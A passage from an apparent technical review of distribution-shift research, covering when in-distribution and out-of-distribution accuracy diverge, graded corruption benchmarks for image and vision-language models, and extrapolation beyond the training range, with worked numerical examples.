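| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 60% | 72% | 63% | −1 |
| 10% | 62% | 23% | −4.33 |

In plot B, each model's accuracy falls in a straight line. In plot A, the line through the two models flattens and then slopes downward. The model with the higher ID accuracy does better until the background predicts the correct label less than 75% of the time, and then it does worse. So the ranking of models can reverse even when each model's accuracy falls smoothly.

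Teney and colleagues looked for an inverse relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten more seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary models. They then repeated the retraining with a method that trains 24 copies of the last layer at once and penalizes copies for responding to the same features. The penalty produces models that ordinary training would rarely reach.

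Within almost all ten groups, ordinary models that trained for longer had slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. Their ID accuracies were so close together that the pattern was sometimes visible only in an enlarged plot. The models trained with the penalty covered a much wider range of ID accuracy, which made the pattern obvious. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a peak and then fell.

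To show how earlier work could have missed this, Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models with ten passes of training and plotted all ten groups together. The falling lines vanished and the points formed a vertical line, as in the plot by Wenzel and colleagues. The groups differ in their overall OOD accuracy, and these differences hide the trend within each group.

Researchers normally keep the version of a model with the highest ID accuracy and discard the rest, which has the same effect. If OOD accuracy peaks before ID accuracy does, the best version under the shift never appears in their results.

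Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations to varying degrees on four of five further datasets, this time without the special penalty. On a collection of research papers that shifts over time, and on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, selecting by ID accuracy led to clearly different training stages and methods than selecting by OOD accuracy. They also found inverse correlations in other researchers' published results. One was in natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Three test sets with severe shifts showed an inverse correlation, while the same researchers' question-answering tests, which had milder shifts, showed a positive one.

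This refutes the claim that inverse correlations don't occur in practice, but much of the linear trend still holds. On Camelyon17, the large effect comes from models that someone would have to train deliberately, and the effect among ordinary models is small. Miller and colleagues' conjecture covers only ERM models and shifts like that from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1. Teney and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no reliable way to identify the models with high OOD accuracy. Someone with no labelled data from the new source therefore knows that ID accuracy may be misleading, but not what to use instead.

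### Memorized labelling errors

Sanyal and colleagues show that errors in the training labels can also reverse the trend. Large networks often fit their training data perfectly, including the examples with wrong labels. A wrong label contradicts the features that determine the class, so the network can fit it only by using nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the class but happen to set that example apart. Using them may barely reduce ID accuracy, but accuracy can fall a lot under a shift that changes them.

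Their theorem is about a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. The shift moves only nuisance features. The theorem needs three conditions:

1. The classifier uses k nuisance features, and each of their weights has a size of at least τ and at most M.
2. On average, the shift pushes against these weights by at least γ per unit of weight.
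3. The classifier's positive totals are small, with none above τγk.

Then the probability that the shift turns a given positive prediction into a negative one is at least 1 − exp(−Γ), where

Γ = k · (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

C is the largest positive total, and σ measures how much the shift varies at random in each feature.

For example, let every nuisance weight be 0.01 and let the shift push each feature by 0.1 in the harmful direction, with σ = 1 and C = 0.5. Each feature lowers the total by 0.001 on average, so 100 features lower it by 0.1, which is too little for the theorem to guarantee anything. With 1,000 features the total falls by 1, and at least 71% of positive predictions flip. With 4,000 features, more than 99.99% flip. The shift in each feature is the same in all three cases, and the classifier fails because it relies on more features.

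Sanyal and colleagues argue that the three conditions are common, and they relax two of them. The third need not hold for every example, because the result applies to whatever share of examples has small totals. The second requires the shift to push against the weights. This is likely for one of the classes, because a shift is unlikely to be exactly neutral, and one that pushes in the helpful direction for one class pushes in the harmful direction for the other.

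The theorem also explains why more training data can lower OOD accuracy. If 5% of labels are wrong, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of wrong labels from 50 to 5,000. A network that memorizes all of them needs more nuisance features, so k grows. In simulations with linear models, more data always raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when some labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10, more data raised OOD accuracy.

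Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on images using Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour partly predicts the label, which is whether the digit is below five. They flipped some labels at random and trained small networks until the networks made no errors on the training data. They then tested the networks on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were flipped, and moved in opposite directions when many were.

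They also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the type of building or land use. They varied the architecture, width, learning rate and weight decay.

| Training labels | Do the networks fit them exactly? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noise added with probability 0.5 | Yes | Negative |
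| Noise added with probability 0.5 | No (early stopping, stronger regularization or narrower networks) | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

The misleading link between region and label reversed the trend only when the labels were also noisy and the networks memorized the noisy labels. Further experiments indicated that the link was necessary too in these datasets. Stopping training early kept the trend positive, which agrees with the finding of Teney and colleagues that OOD accuracy can peak before ID accuracy does.

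In the satellite experiment, Sanyal and colleagues added both the label noise and the misleading link themselves, and they used far more noise than a carefully labelled dataset would contain. The results therefore show that the combination can reverse the trend, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. A reversal is most likely in datasets collected automatically from the web, because they are large and contain many label errors.

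### Benchmarks that can't reveal the problem

Researchers have designed many training methods to stop networks from relying on spurious features, but plain ERM often has the highest OOD accuracy on the usual benchmarks. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because the benchmarks don't contain the shifts on which relying on spurious features would lower accuracy, not because such features rarely lower it.

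Salaudeen and others derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that the linear trend disappears when these conditions hold. Their earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, described one such condition in words. The relation between the spurious feature and the label must reverse in the new data, or become weak enough compared with the noise.

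The animal example shows why slightly weakening the link between background and animal isn't enough to test a method. If the background predicts the animal correctly 80% of the time in the new data, the model that relies mostly on background scores 79% and the one that relies mostly on shape scores 76%. A method that taught the network to ignore the background would therefore look like a failure. If the background is correct 10% of the time, the same method would score 39 points higher than the model that relies on background.

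Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most leading benchmarks show the linear trend, which suggests that these benchmarks can't test whether models rely on spurious features. The researchers list the few that can, and for new benchmarks they recommend looking for abrupt changes in the world, such as a pandemic.

However, whether a benchmark is misspecified depends on its purpose. Satellite images from later years are a poor test of whether networks use spurious features, but a good test of how well networks will do on such images. If the linear trend holds there, relying on spurious features did not hurt the better models on average, which is useful to know for someone who has to deploy one of them.

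### Averages that hide a reversal

Another team led by Salaudeen looked inside the test sets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that a test set can follow the linear trend as a whole while a large part of it follows the opposite one. Their procedure, OODSelect, has four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure each one's ID accuracy.
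2. Record in a table which OOD examples each model gets right.
3. Choose a subset size S. Give every OOD example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent so that the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples becomes as low as possible. A penalty keeps the sum of the weights close to S.
4. Test the selected examples on models that played no part in the selection.

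The team uses 60% of the models for selection, 20% for tuning and 20% for final testing. Correlations are on the probit scale, and they treat anything between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The last column shows the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models and so is less sensitive to a few extreme ones.

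| Dataset and new source | OOD examples | Correlation on all of them | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, another hospital system | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments), other demographic groups | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
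| VLCS (photographs), another collection | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps), another location | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (pictures of objects), sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues found a reversed subset larger than half the test set only for the chest X-rays. CivilComments might have one too, because they tried no size between 25,000 and 50,000. They say that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions, but the rank correlations for the subsets in the table are positive at hospital 5 and on PACS. A few unusual models probably produce much of the reversal on those two datasets. The evidence is much stronger for CivilComments and the chest X-rays. A chest X-ray subset of 40,000 has correlations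 of −0.97 and −0.98 by the two measures.

The two Camelyon17 hospitals show a strong trend on their full test sets, although Miller and colleagues found none on theirs. The sizes of the test sets suggest that Miller and colleagues used different hospitals, and their models were different too. At hospital 5, the ordinary correlation is 0.80 but the rank correlation is only 0.48, which could be because a few very weak models extend the range and raise the ordinary correlation.

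### Does the selection create the reversal?

An obvious objection is that anyone who picks examples to break a trend will break it. This is certainly true for two models. Suppose that on 100 pictures both models are right on 65, only the weaker one is right on 5, only the stronger one is right on 10, and both are wrong on 20. The stronger model is then 75% accurate and the weaker one 70%. If the 10 pictures that only the stronger model got right are deleted, the weaker model is 78% accurate on the remaining 90 and the stronger one 72%. Any two models have a large subset on which their order reverses, as long as each gets some pictures right that the other gets wrong.

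A single subset has to reverse the ranking of hundreds of models, and step 4 requires that it also reverse the ranking of models that were not used to choose it. If each model's errors came from chance differences in its training, a subset that reversed one group would not reverse the next. The correlations on the held-out models are strongly negative, so better models in general tend to do worse on these examples.

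Random subsets of the same size kept the positive trend in every dataset, which shows only that the reversal depended on how the examples were selected. To check whether difficulty or bad labels explained the reversal, the team also tested the examples that models most often got wrong. On small subsets of these, the correlation was usually near zero because almost every model failed. On the chest X-rays, it was −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest examples but 0.84 for the hardest 55,000. When the team selected examples using one family of architectures and tested them on another, such as ResNets and vision transformers, the reversal on the chest X-rays changed in strength but persisted.

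Wrong test labels remain a possible cause of the reversal in tasks with two classes. A good model's prediction will usually differ from a wrong label, while a random guess will match it half the time. Mislabeled X-rays would therefore reverse the trend for any new group of models too. However, vision-language models that had not trained on the ID data showed a positive correlation of 0.94 on the selected X-rays, which would be unlikely if most of the labels were wrong. The team cautions against relying much on this result, because the vision-language models may have trained on the public datasets.

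The evidence that the selected images share a meaningful feature is weaker. Subsets of different sizes overlap more than expected by chance. In the chest X-rays, 68% of the selected images show a condition in the category "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of the full set, and the mix of sex and race also differs. In the camera-trap pictures, the procedure tended to leave out centred bobcats in daylight and keep half-hidden ones photographed in infrared. The team also asked language models to describe what the selected pictures had in common, but the answers were inconsistent. The reversal is real for some of these test sets, but Salaudeen and colleagues haven't identified a spurious feature that causes it.

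A reversal on 77% of the X-rays could come from a minority of those images that favour the weaker models, with the models hardly differing on the rest. The correlation doesn't show how many points of accuracy the better models lose.

### A fact about shifts, or about benchmarks?

On the chest X-rays, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is −0.02 for a selected subset of 60,000 images and 0.85 for all 71,433. Adding the other 16% of images is enough to produce the linear trend, so a hospital with a different mix of patients could have a much weaker trend or none.

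But the trend isn't just a product of averaging. The nearly perfect lines on the rebuilt test sets and the later satellite images come from data collected to test models on new examples, not to produce a straight line. Many users also care about the average. Someone who will use a model on the same mix of images as the test set should still pick the one with the highest ID accuracy, even if the trend reverses on a subset. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in one version of their abstract that the trend is "often" an artifact of aggregation, and in the conference version that it "can be" one. Their data support the weaker wording, because in several datasets the reversed subset is small or fragile.

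Researchers still disagree about which shifts models will meet in use. The trend will usually hold if spurious features usually become only somewhat less reliable, but it will fail if their correlation with the label sometimes reverses, and a linear trend on a benchmark doesn't rule out such reversals. Nobody has a random sample of real deployments from which to estimate how common each case is. Salaudeen and colleagues add that some spurious correlations, such as the one between occupation and gender, exist almost everywhere. A recommendation system that relies on them can score well on average in training and in use while treating some people badly.

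The OODSelect paper recommends running the method on every new benchmark and reporting accuracy on the subsets it finds. This requires many trained models, between 710 and 4,200 per dataset in the paper's experiments. It also requires labels for the new data, so it can't help someone who has only unlabelled examples from a new hospital.

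## Accuracy as one shift grows stronger

The best-known graded image sets for severity curves (plot B) are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which have five levels of severity. Researchers often report only a model's average over the five levels, but very different curves can have the same average.

Suppose one network scores 90, 88, 85, 80 and 72% on five increasing levels of fog, while another scores 94, 93, 92, 91 and 45%. Both average 83%. The second network is more accurate at the first four levels but drops 46 points at the fifth, so it is the better choice for light fog but not for heavy fog.

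A test at a single level of shift also can't distinguish a gradual decline from a late collapse, because both can give the same accuracy without the shift and at the tested level. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* that most benchmarks test only one roughly fixed degree of each shift. ImageNet-C includes several levels of each corruption, but Li and colleagues note that its creators did not analyse the levels separately.

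### Ten levels of noise on handwritten digits

Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise at ten levels to MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, and measured accuracy at each level. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the standard deviation of the noise rises in steps of 0.08, from 0.08 at level 1 to 0.8 at level 10. They trained networks only on clean digits and level 1, so levels 2 to 10 are outside the training range.

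They used ERM and more than 20 methods designed to improve accuracy on sources absent from training. For each method they trained 20 networks with different random starts and settings. The architectures included a small four-layer network with 0.37 million parameters and ResNet-50, with about 25 million. The table shows ERM and four of the other methods. Each figure is the average accuracy, in percent, of the three networks that did best at level 4.

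| Method | Small network, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | ResNet-50, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| Mixup (trains on blends of two pictures) | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| CAD (hides the noise level from the last layer) | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 50.6 | 30.5 |
| VREx (evens out the loss across noise levels) | 90.1 | 74.3 | 53.4 | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |
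| Spectral decoupling (penalizes large output scores) | 81.7 | 57.7 | 35.7 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |

With ERM, the small network lost 30 points of accuracy between levels 4 and 5 and another 21 points by level 6. ResNet-50 fell from 97.4% at level 4 to 54.8% at level 6. The three ResNet-50 networks had almost the same accuracy at level 4, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, but at level 6 the standard deviation was 14.6 points. Their level 4 scores were therefore little help in predicting how each would do at level 6.

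The special methods changed where accuracy fell but didn't prevent the decline. Their benefit also depended on the architecture. At level 4, VREx was 12 points more accurate than ERM in the small network but 33 points less accurate in ResNet-50, where its accuracy halved in a single step.

### What counts as abrupt

These drops look like a collapse, but accuracy can fall this way even when the underlying change is perfectly steady. Suppose a network's accuracy at shift magnitude t is

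accuracy = Φ(1.645 − 0.5t)

One way to get this formula is to give each picture a margin, a number that is positive when the network classifies the picture correctly. Without shift, the margins follow a normal distribution with mean 1.645 and standard deviation 1, and each unit of shift lowers every margin by 0.5.

| t | Probit value | Accuracy | Points lost since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
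| 0 | 1.645 | 95% | – |
| 1 | 1.145 | 87% | 8 |
| 2 | 0.645 | 74% | 13 |
| 3 | 0.145 | 56% | 18 |
| 4 | −0.355 | 36% | 20 |
| 5 | −0.855 | 20% | 16 |

On the probit scale, accuracy falls in a straight line as the shift grows, with no breaking point. Raw accuracy drops more than twice as much at the fourth step as at the first. Few images have margins near zero at first, so a small reduction in margin causes few new errors. Later, the middle of the margin distribution crosses zero, and each step causes many more.

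ERM's ResNet-50 accuracies behave much like this example. They are 97.4, 84.0 and 54.8% at levels 4, 5 and 6, or about 1.94, 0.99 and 0.12 on the probit scale, so the probit value drops by 0.95 and then by 0.87. A straight line through levels 4 and 5 on the probit scale would predict 52% at level 6, three points below the actual average. A straight line in raw accuracy would predict 71%.

The error rate rose about sixfold in one step, from 2.6% to 16%, and the harm to users is the same whichever scale is used. The probit scale is useful for judging whether earlier measurements could have predicted the later ones.

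Two features of the experiment limit this interpretation. First, Li and colleagues chose these networks for their accuracy at level 4. Some probably did unusually well at that level by luck, which makes the first drop look larger than it would for a typical network. Second, random guessing among ten digits gives 10% accuracy, a probit value of −1.28, so every curve has to flatten out near that level. The formula above predicts 9% at t = 6, which is below chance. Correcting for guessing makes little difference at the levels in question. Subtracting the 10% and rescaling to the remaining range gives ResNet-50 steps of 0.97 and 0.93, which are even closer to equal.

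### A break that survives the change of scale

The equal steps between levels 4 and 6 show how accuracy falls once the decline is under way, but not how the decline began. Li and colleagues also picked networks for their accuracy on clean digits and tested them at all ten levels. The figures below are for the three best of these networks under each method, and their values suggest that they come from the small network.

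| Noise level | ERM accuracy | ERM probit value | Mixup accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 2.49 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 2.21 | 98.9% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 1.92 | 98.0% |
| 3 | 82.7% | 0.94 | 93.8% |
| 4 | 48.4% | −0.04 | 81.1% |
| 5 | 22.0% | −0.77 | 64.7% |
| 6 | 12.9% | −1.13 | 49.5% |
| 7 | 10.0% | −1.28 | 38.7% |

ERM's accuracy falls by about 0.29 probit units at each of the first two steps and by 0.98 at each of the next two. The decline therefore has a breaking point at level 2, one level beyond the training range, on both the raw and the probit scale. Extending the probit line through levels 0 to 2 would predict 95% accuracy at level 3 and 91% at level 4, but actual accuracy was 83% and 48%.

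Plotting accuracy against the variance of the noise, which is the square of its standard deviation, makes the break less sharp, but the accuracy lost per unit of variance still doubles after level 2.

ResNet-50 probably has a similar break at a higher level. Even a network with 99.9% accuracy on clean digits, a probit value of 3.09, would lose only about 0.29 per level on average in falling to 1.94 at level 4, compared with 0.95 in the next step. Choosing networks by their level-4 accuracy exaggerates the contrast but is unlikely to account for a threefold difference.

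The smooth decline derived from the Gaussian model has no such break. Li and colleagues suggest that ERM networks rely on local details of the digits, which noise easily corrupts, and that the break comes when these details stop predicting the label. They compared an ERM network with a CAD network using GradCAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influence a network's output. The ERM network responded to small local patches, while the CAD network responded more to the overall shape of the digit. This fits the explanation, but the comparison covers two networks and a few example pictures.

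The second table also shows how much accuracy depends on the data used to pick the networks. ERM networks picked on clean digits had 48.4% accuracy at level 4, while those picked at level 4 had 77.8%. Picking networks at level 4 moved the curve about one noise level to the right. Users seldom have labelled data from the strong end of a shift, so their accuracy would be closer to the lower figure.

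### Models that change places

ERM and Mixup are within a point of each other up to level 2 and 33 points apart at level 4. Testing only up to level 2 would have made them look equally robust.

The order of the methods can also reverse as the shift grows. In the small network, CAD was about a point ahead of Mixup at level 4 and about 11 points behind it at level 6. Another method, DANN, was two points behind ERM on clean digits and 13 points ahead at level 5, although results at that level varied widely between networks. Across all the methods, networks that did best under mild noise often did significantly worse than others under strong noise. Li and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 images that they darkened while adding the grainy noise of low-light photography. With larger networks, the differences under strong shift shrank but did not disappear.

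Training on more noise levels narrowed the gaps slowly. It also reduced the special methods' advantage over ERM, which suggests that part of their benefit came from making up for missing data.

### Training on the strong end of the scale

A practical response to a breaking point is to add strongly shifted examples to the training data in the hope of also protecting against milder shifts. Li and colleagues tested this by training ERM networks on clean pictures plus pictures from one shifted level, then measuring accuracy at all levels. They averaged the results of 20 networks for each combination.

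Networks trained on strong noise were generally more robust to milder noise too. For digits rotated in steps of 10 degrees up to 80, adding rotated digits to the training data improved robustness to smaller rotations only when the added rotation was moderate. Adding digits with a very large rotation did not ensure accuracy at smaller angles, and at the smallest angles accuracy could be lower than for networks trained on upright digits alone.

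On darkened CIFAR-10 pictures, adding level 5 to the training data protected the networks at milder levels, but adding level 10, the darkest, significantly reduced accuracy at milder levels and also reduced it on clean pictures. Impulse noise on digits gave a similar result. The larger network helped, but the gap remained, and the special methods brought only limited improvement.

Training data from both ends of a scale doesn't necessarily prepare a network for the middle. A digit rotated by 40 degrees resembles neither an upright digit nor one rotated by 80, and a network can learn the two ends separately. Noise may differ because what a network learns in order to find a digit under heavy noise still works under lighter noise. Li and colleagues do not test this explanation. They conclude that, for some tasks, only training data from a given level of shift dependably protects accuracy at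 that level.

### An early break in CLIP features

Pretraining on a huge collection of images did not delay the breaking point when Li and colleagues tested it. They froze CLIP networks and trained a logistic regression on the networks' outputs to recognize the digits, using only clean digits. On clean digits, this classifier did as well as a network trained from scratch. With level 1 noise, a standard deviation of 0.08, the ResNet-50 version fell more than 40 points behind that network, and the gap kept growing until the noise was moderate. A vision transformer version did slightly better but followed the same pattern.

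Under rotation, by contrast, the pretrained networks were slightly worse than those trained from scratch at small and moderate angles and much better at large ones. Li and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise is very rare in CLIP's training images and that rotated objects are more common. If so, the same network can have an early break for one shift and a late one for another, depending on its pretraining data.

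The pretrained networks were frozen while the others could adapt every layer to the digits, so the comparison does not separate the effects of pretraining and freezing. The early loss of accuracy therefore applies to frozen CLIP features with a new last layer, and fine-tuning the whole network might change it. Including a little noise in the classifier's training sometimes improved robustness considerably, so the frozen features still held usable information about noisy digits.

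In a harder test, the networks had to tell 15 bird species apart as noise grew or resolution fell. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were generally more robust than CLIP, and their lead widened as the shift grew. These birds are ImageNet classes, so the ImageNet networks had already trained to tell them apart. The test set had only 750 pictures, so small differences are unreliable.

### Shifts made with an image generator

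Friedman and Chowers found accuracy curves without a visible break. Besides the rotated half-space described earlier, they tested classifiers on a region that grew beyond the training half and on inputs more spread out than the training inputs. They ran all three tests with CIFAR-10-like pictures and with ten ImageNet classes. Spreading out the inputs lowered accuracy the most.

The loss of accuracy was mostly linear in the distance to the nearest training pictures, but the slope of the line differed between models:

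- Random alterations of the training pictures made the slope gentler for every model tested, though the accuracy drop remained around 10%.
- Doubling the number of training pictures from the same region left a ResNet's robustness almost unchanged.
- A ResNet trained on pictures from the generator's whole input space was completely robust.
- Convolutional networks were more robust than a vision transformer, an MLP-Mixer and a support vector machine.

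The second and third results support the idea that robustness depends on the range the training data covers rather than the amount of data within that range. Random alterations may also work because they widen the range.

The linear finding is compatible with the breaks in Li and colleagues' data. Any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short stretch. In the worked example above, accuracy falls by 13, 18 and 20 points in three successive steps, and those drops could easily look like a line on a scattered plot. The generator also only produces pictures similar to its own training pictures, so these shifts never hide the object as heavy noise does. A line fitted inside that range doesn't show what happens beyond it.

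### A scale set by human difficulty

In ImageNet-C, level 3 fog and level 3 blur may differ in difficulty. The benchmark adjusts for the errors of a reference model, so its scale depends on that model's peculiarities. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) uses people as the reference instead.

They started from published data in which people sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. The data cover 65 conditions, each a type of distortion at one strength, with four participants per condition. The score for a condition is

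Δ = (mean logit accuracy on distorted pictures − mean logit accuracy on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation on undistorted pictures

If people averaged 94% on undistorted pictures and 73% on distorted ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, Δ would be about −3.5. Conditions with the same Δ are about equally hard for people, even if they look different.

Statistical clustering divided the scores into four groups. In the mildest, people did about as well as on undistorted pictures. In the next, their accuracy fell moderately, and in the third it fell further and at different rates for different distortions. In the last, they were guessing. Xu and colleagues leave out the last group when they compare models with people, because its pictures no longer contain enough information. An average over severity levels that included these pictures would count a model as fragile for failing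 at something nobody can do.

Human accuracy varied less across types of distortion than model accuracy did. Models usually beat people on the mildest group, but people often did better than models under strong low-pass filtering, which blurs away fine detail.

Xu and colleagues also found that the ranking of model types changed with difficulty, but they were ranking how human-like the models' mistakes were. They measured how often a model and a person failed on the same pictures and how often they gave the same wrong answer. Convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers under moderate difficulty, but the transformers' mistakes were more human-like under greater difficulty. Vision-language models ranked high in both conditions. These rankings don't measure accuracy. The transformers' mistakes were the least human-like under moderate difficulty, although the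 transformers were often at least as accurate as other models.

The scale is better for comparing distortions, but it doesn't define what counts as abrupt. Whether a curve bends still depends on using logits, and the positions on the axis are uncertain because each condition had four people.

### Graded tests for vision-language models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is the largest of the recent tests. It covers 11 open models from four families on two multiple-choice exams. The pictures were altered with 42 corruptions, each at low, middle and high severity, and seven on-off changes such as flipping the picture, for a total of 133 settings. The models also answered the questions without pictures.

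A corruption's severity level was a weak predictor of how much accuracy fell. On MMBench, a benchmark that depends heavily on the images, severe darkening lowered the average accuracy of nine models by 1.6 points, while mild glass blur lowered it by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric distortion. Turning the images upside down, which has no severity level, lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at their highest level.

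This result compares different corruptions, whose levels Saxena and colleagues set largely by how strong they look, so it doesn't mean that a stronger glass blur is easier than a mild one. But it does mean that a developer can't treat "low severity" as safe. Depending on the model, about 65% to 90% of the low-severity corruptions lowered its MMBench score by at most one point, but others lowered it by up to 10.8 points. Molmo2-8B had the highest share of harmless low-severity corruptions, 90.5%, and also the largest single loss, 33.9 points.

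A flat severity curve can mean that a model is robust, or that the pictures add little to its score. Molmo2-8B scored 88.4% on MMBench with pictures and 40% without, so corrupting the pictures could cut its score by about 48 points. On MMMU-Pro, a harder exam that relies more on reasoning, Gemma-3-12B scored 33.0% with pictures and 22.2% without. Corruption lowered its score with pictures by at most 9.9 points, but this was over 90% of what the pictures contributed.

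*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 systems with 14 corruptions of text, image, video or audio. Five of the corruptions, including dropping words, shuffling words and muting parts of the audio, caused most of the drop in performance. The most harmful corruptions were largely the same at different severities.

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) measures severity by how many of three inputs (text, vision and audio) are corrupted. Every model scored above 85% with none corrupted, and corrupting one input lowered scores by 9 points on average. With all three corrupted, some models scored between 33% and 82% and others below 20%. Much of this split arises because declining to answer can count as correct once two or more inputs are corrupted, and the low-scoring models almost never declined. Scores from that point on therefore measure something different from scores at lower severity,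 and a drop there may reflect a failure to abstain rather than a failure to perceive.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tracked how strongly models favoured the correct option, separating questions they had originally answered correctly from those they had got wrong. As corruption grew more severe, support for the correct option fell in the first group and rose in the second. The study attributes the rise to unstable predictions, since severe corruption changes answers and some become correct by chance.

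Training a model to reason at length seems to change little about how it handles corrupted images. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* compared six reasoning models with the models they came from. Under ordinary corruption, the two models in a pair either both kept or both lost an originally correct answer in 91% of cases on average. On general tasks, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B led its base model by 5.0 points on clean images and 2.2 on corrupted ones. The study averages results over corruptions and does not separate severity levels, so the lead could have shrunk because the reasoning model declined more steeply under strong corruption or because it lost slightly more at every level.

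## Performance inside and beyond the range seen in training

In their noise experiment, Li and colleagues trained ordinary networks on clean digits and digits with the mildest noise, and accuracy fell steeply under much stronger noise. Performance may therefore hold up inside the training range and fall somewhere beyond it. Testing this requires knowing where that range ends, which is easy when a single parameter sets the noise level but much harder for ordinary photographs.

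### Three ways to be new

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, work with pictures that a few known factors fully determine, such as shape, size and position. A test picture can be new in three ways:

- **Interpolation:** a factor takes a value between those in the training data. The model trains on small and large hearts and then sees a medium one.
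- **Recombination** (Schott and colleagues call it composition): the training data contain every value, but not together. The model trains on small hearts and large squares and then sees a small square.
- **Extrapolation:** a factor takes a value beyond those in the training data. The model trains on small and medium hearts and then sees a large one.

For data without known factors, many researchers define the training range as the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. Predicting for an input inside the hull counts as interpolation, and predicting for one outside it counts as extrapolation.

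This definition stops being useful when examples have many features. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples with independent features. A new value of one feature is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001 values, so it falls outside the training range with probability 2/1,001, or about 0.2%. With 100 features, the chance that at least one is outside its training range is 18%, and with 1,000 features it is 86%. A new example is even more likely to be outside the hull, because it can be within the range of every feature but in a corner that contains no training examples.

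Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that above about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the geometric reason: most of a high-dimensional object's volume is near its boundary. For example, shortening a cube's sides by 10% leaves 90% of its volume in one dimension but 0.003% in 100 dimensions. According to *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020), computing the hull is useless if there are more dimensions than examples.

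*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that the CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the convex hull of the training images by about 27% of the hull's diameter. There is no distribution shift between the two sets, and by 2018 the best networks classified 97% of the test images correctly. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that image classification still needs significant extrapolation when the pixels are replaced with 64 features.

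Leaving the convex hull of the training data therefore does not mean that accuracy is about to fall. For tissue slides from a new hospital, nobody can say where the training range ends. The experiments below avoid this problem by varying one known quantity at a time.

### The linear case

Linear regression predicts an outcome Y by multiplying inputs X by coefficients b. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients with the lowest average squared error on the training data, so it is the linear version of ERM. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, proposed a variant that protects against shifts of a chosen size. It needs an observed source of variation A, the anchor, such as the laboratory batch or the location that each example came from. The method splits the prediction error Y − Xb into the part that A explains linearly and the rest, and picks b to minimize

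average of (error not explained by A)² + γ × average of (error explained by A)²

With γ = 1 this is least squares. A larger γ penalizes errors that vary from batch to batch.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this penalized loss equals the worst average squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts are in the directions in which A moved the training data, and their squared size is at most γ times that in training. Setting γ = 5 therefore covers shifts up to √5 (about 2.24) times as large as the typical training shift.

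The guarantee ends at that bound, but the loss doesn't jump there. If a shift moves an input by t, and the model's coefficient differs by d from the input's true effect on the outcome, the prediction is off by an extra d·t. This adds d²t² to the average squared error. Take an invented case where d is 0.5 for least squares and 0.2 for the protected model:

least squares: 1 + 0.25t²

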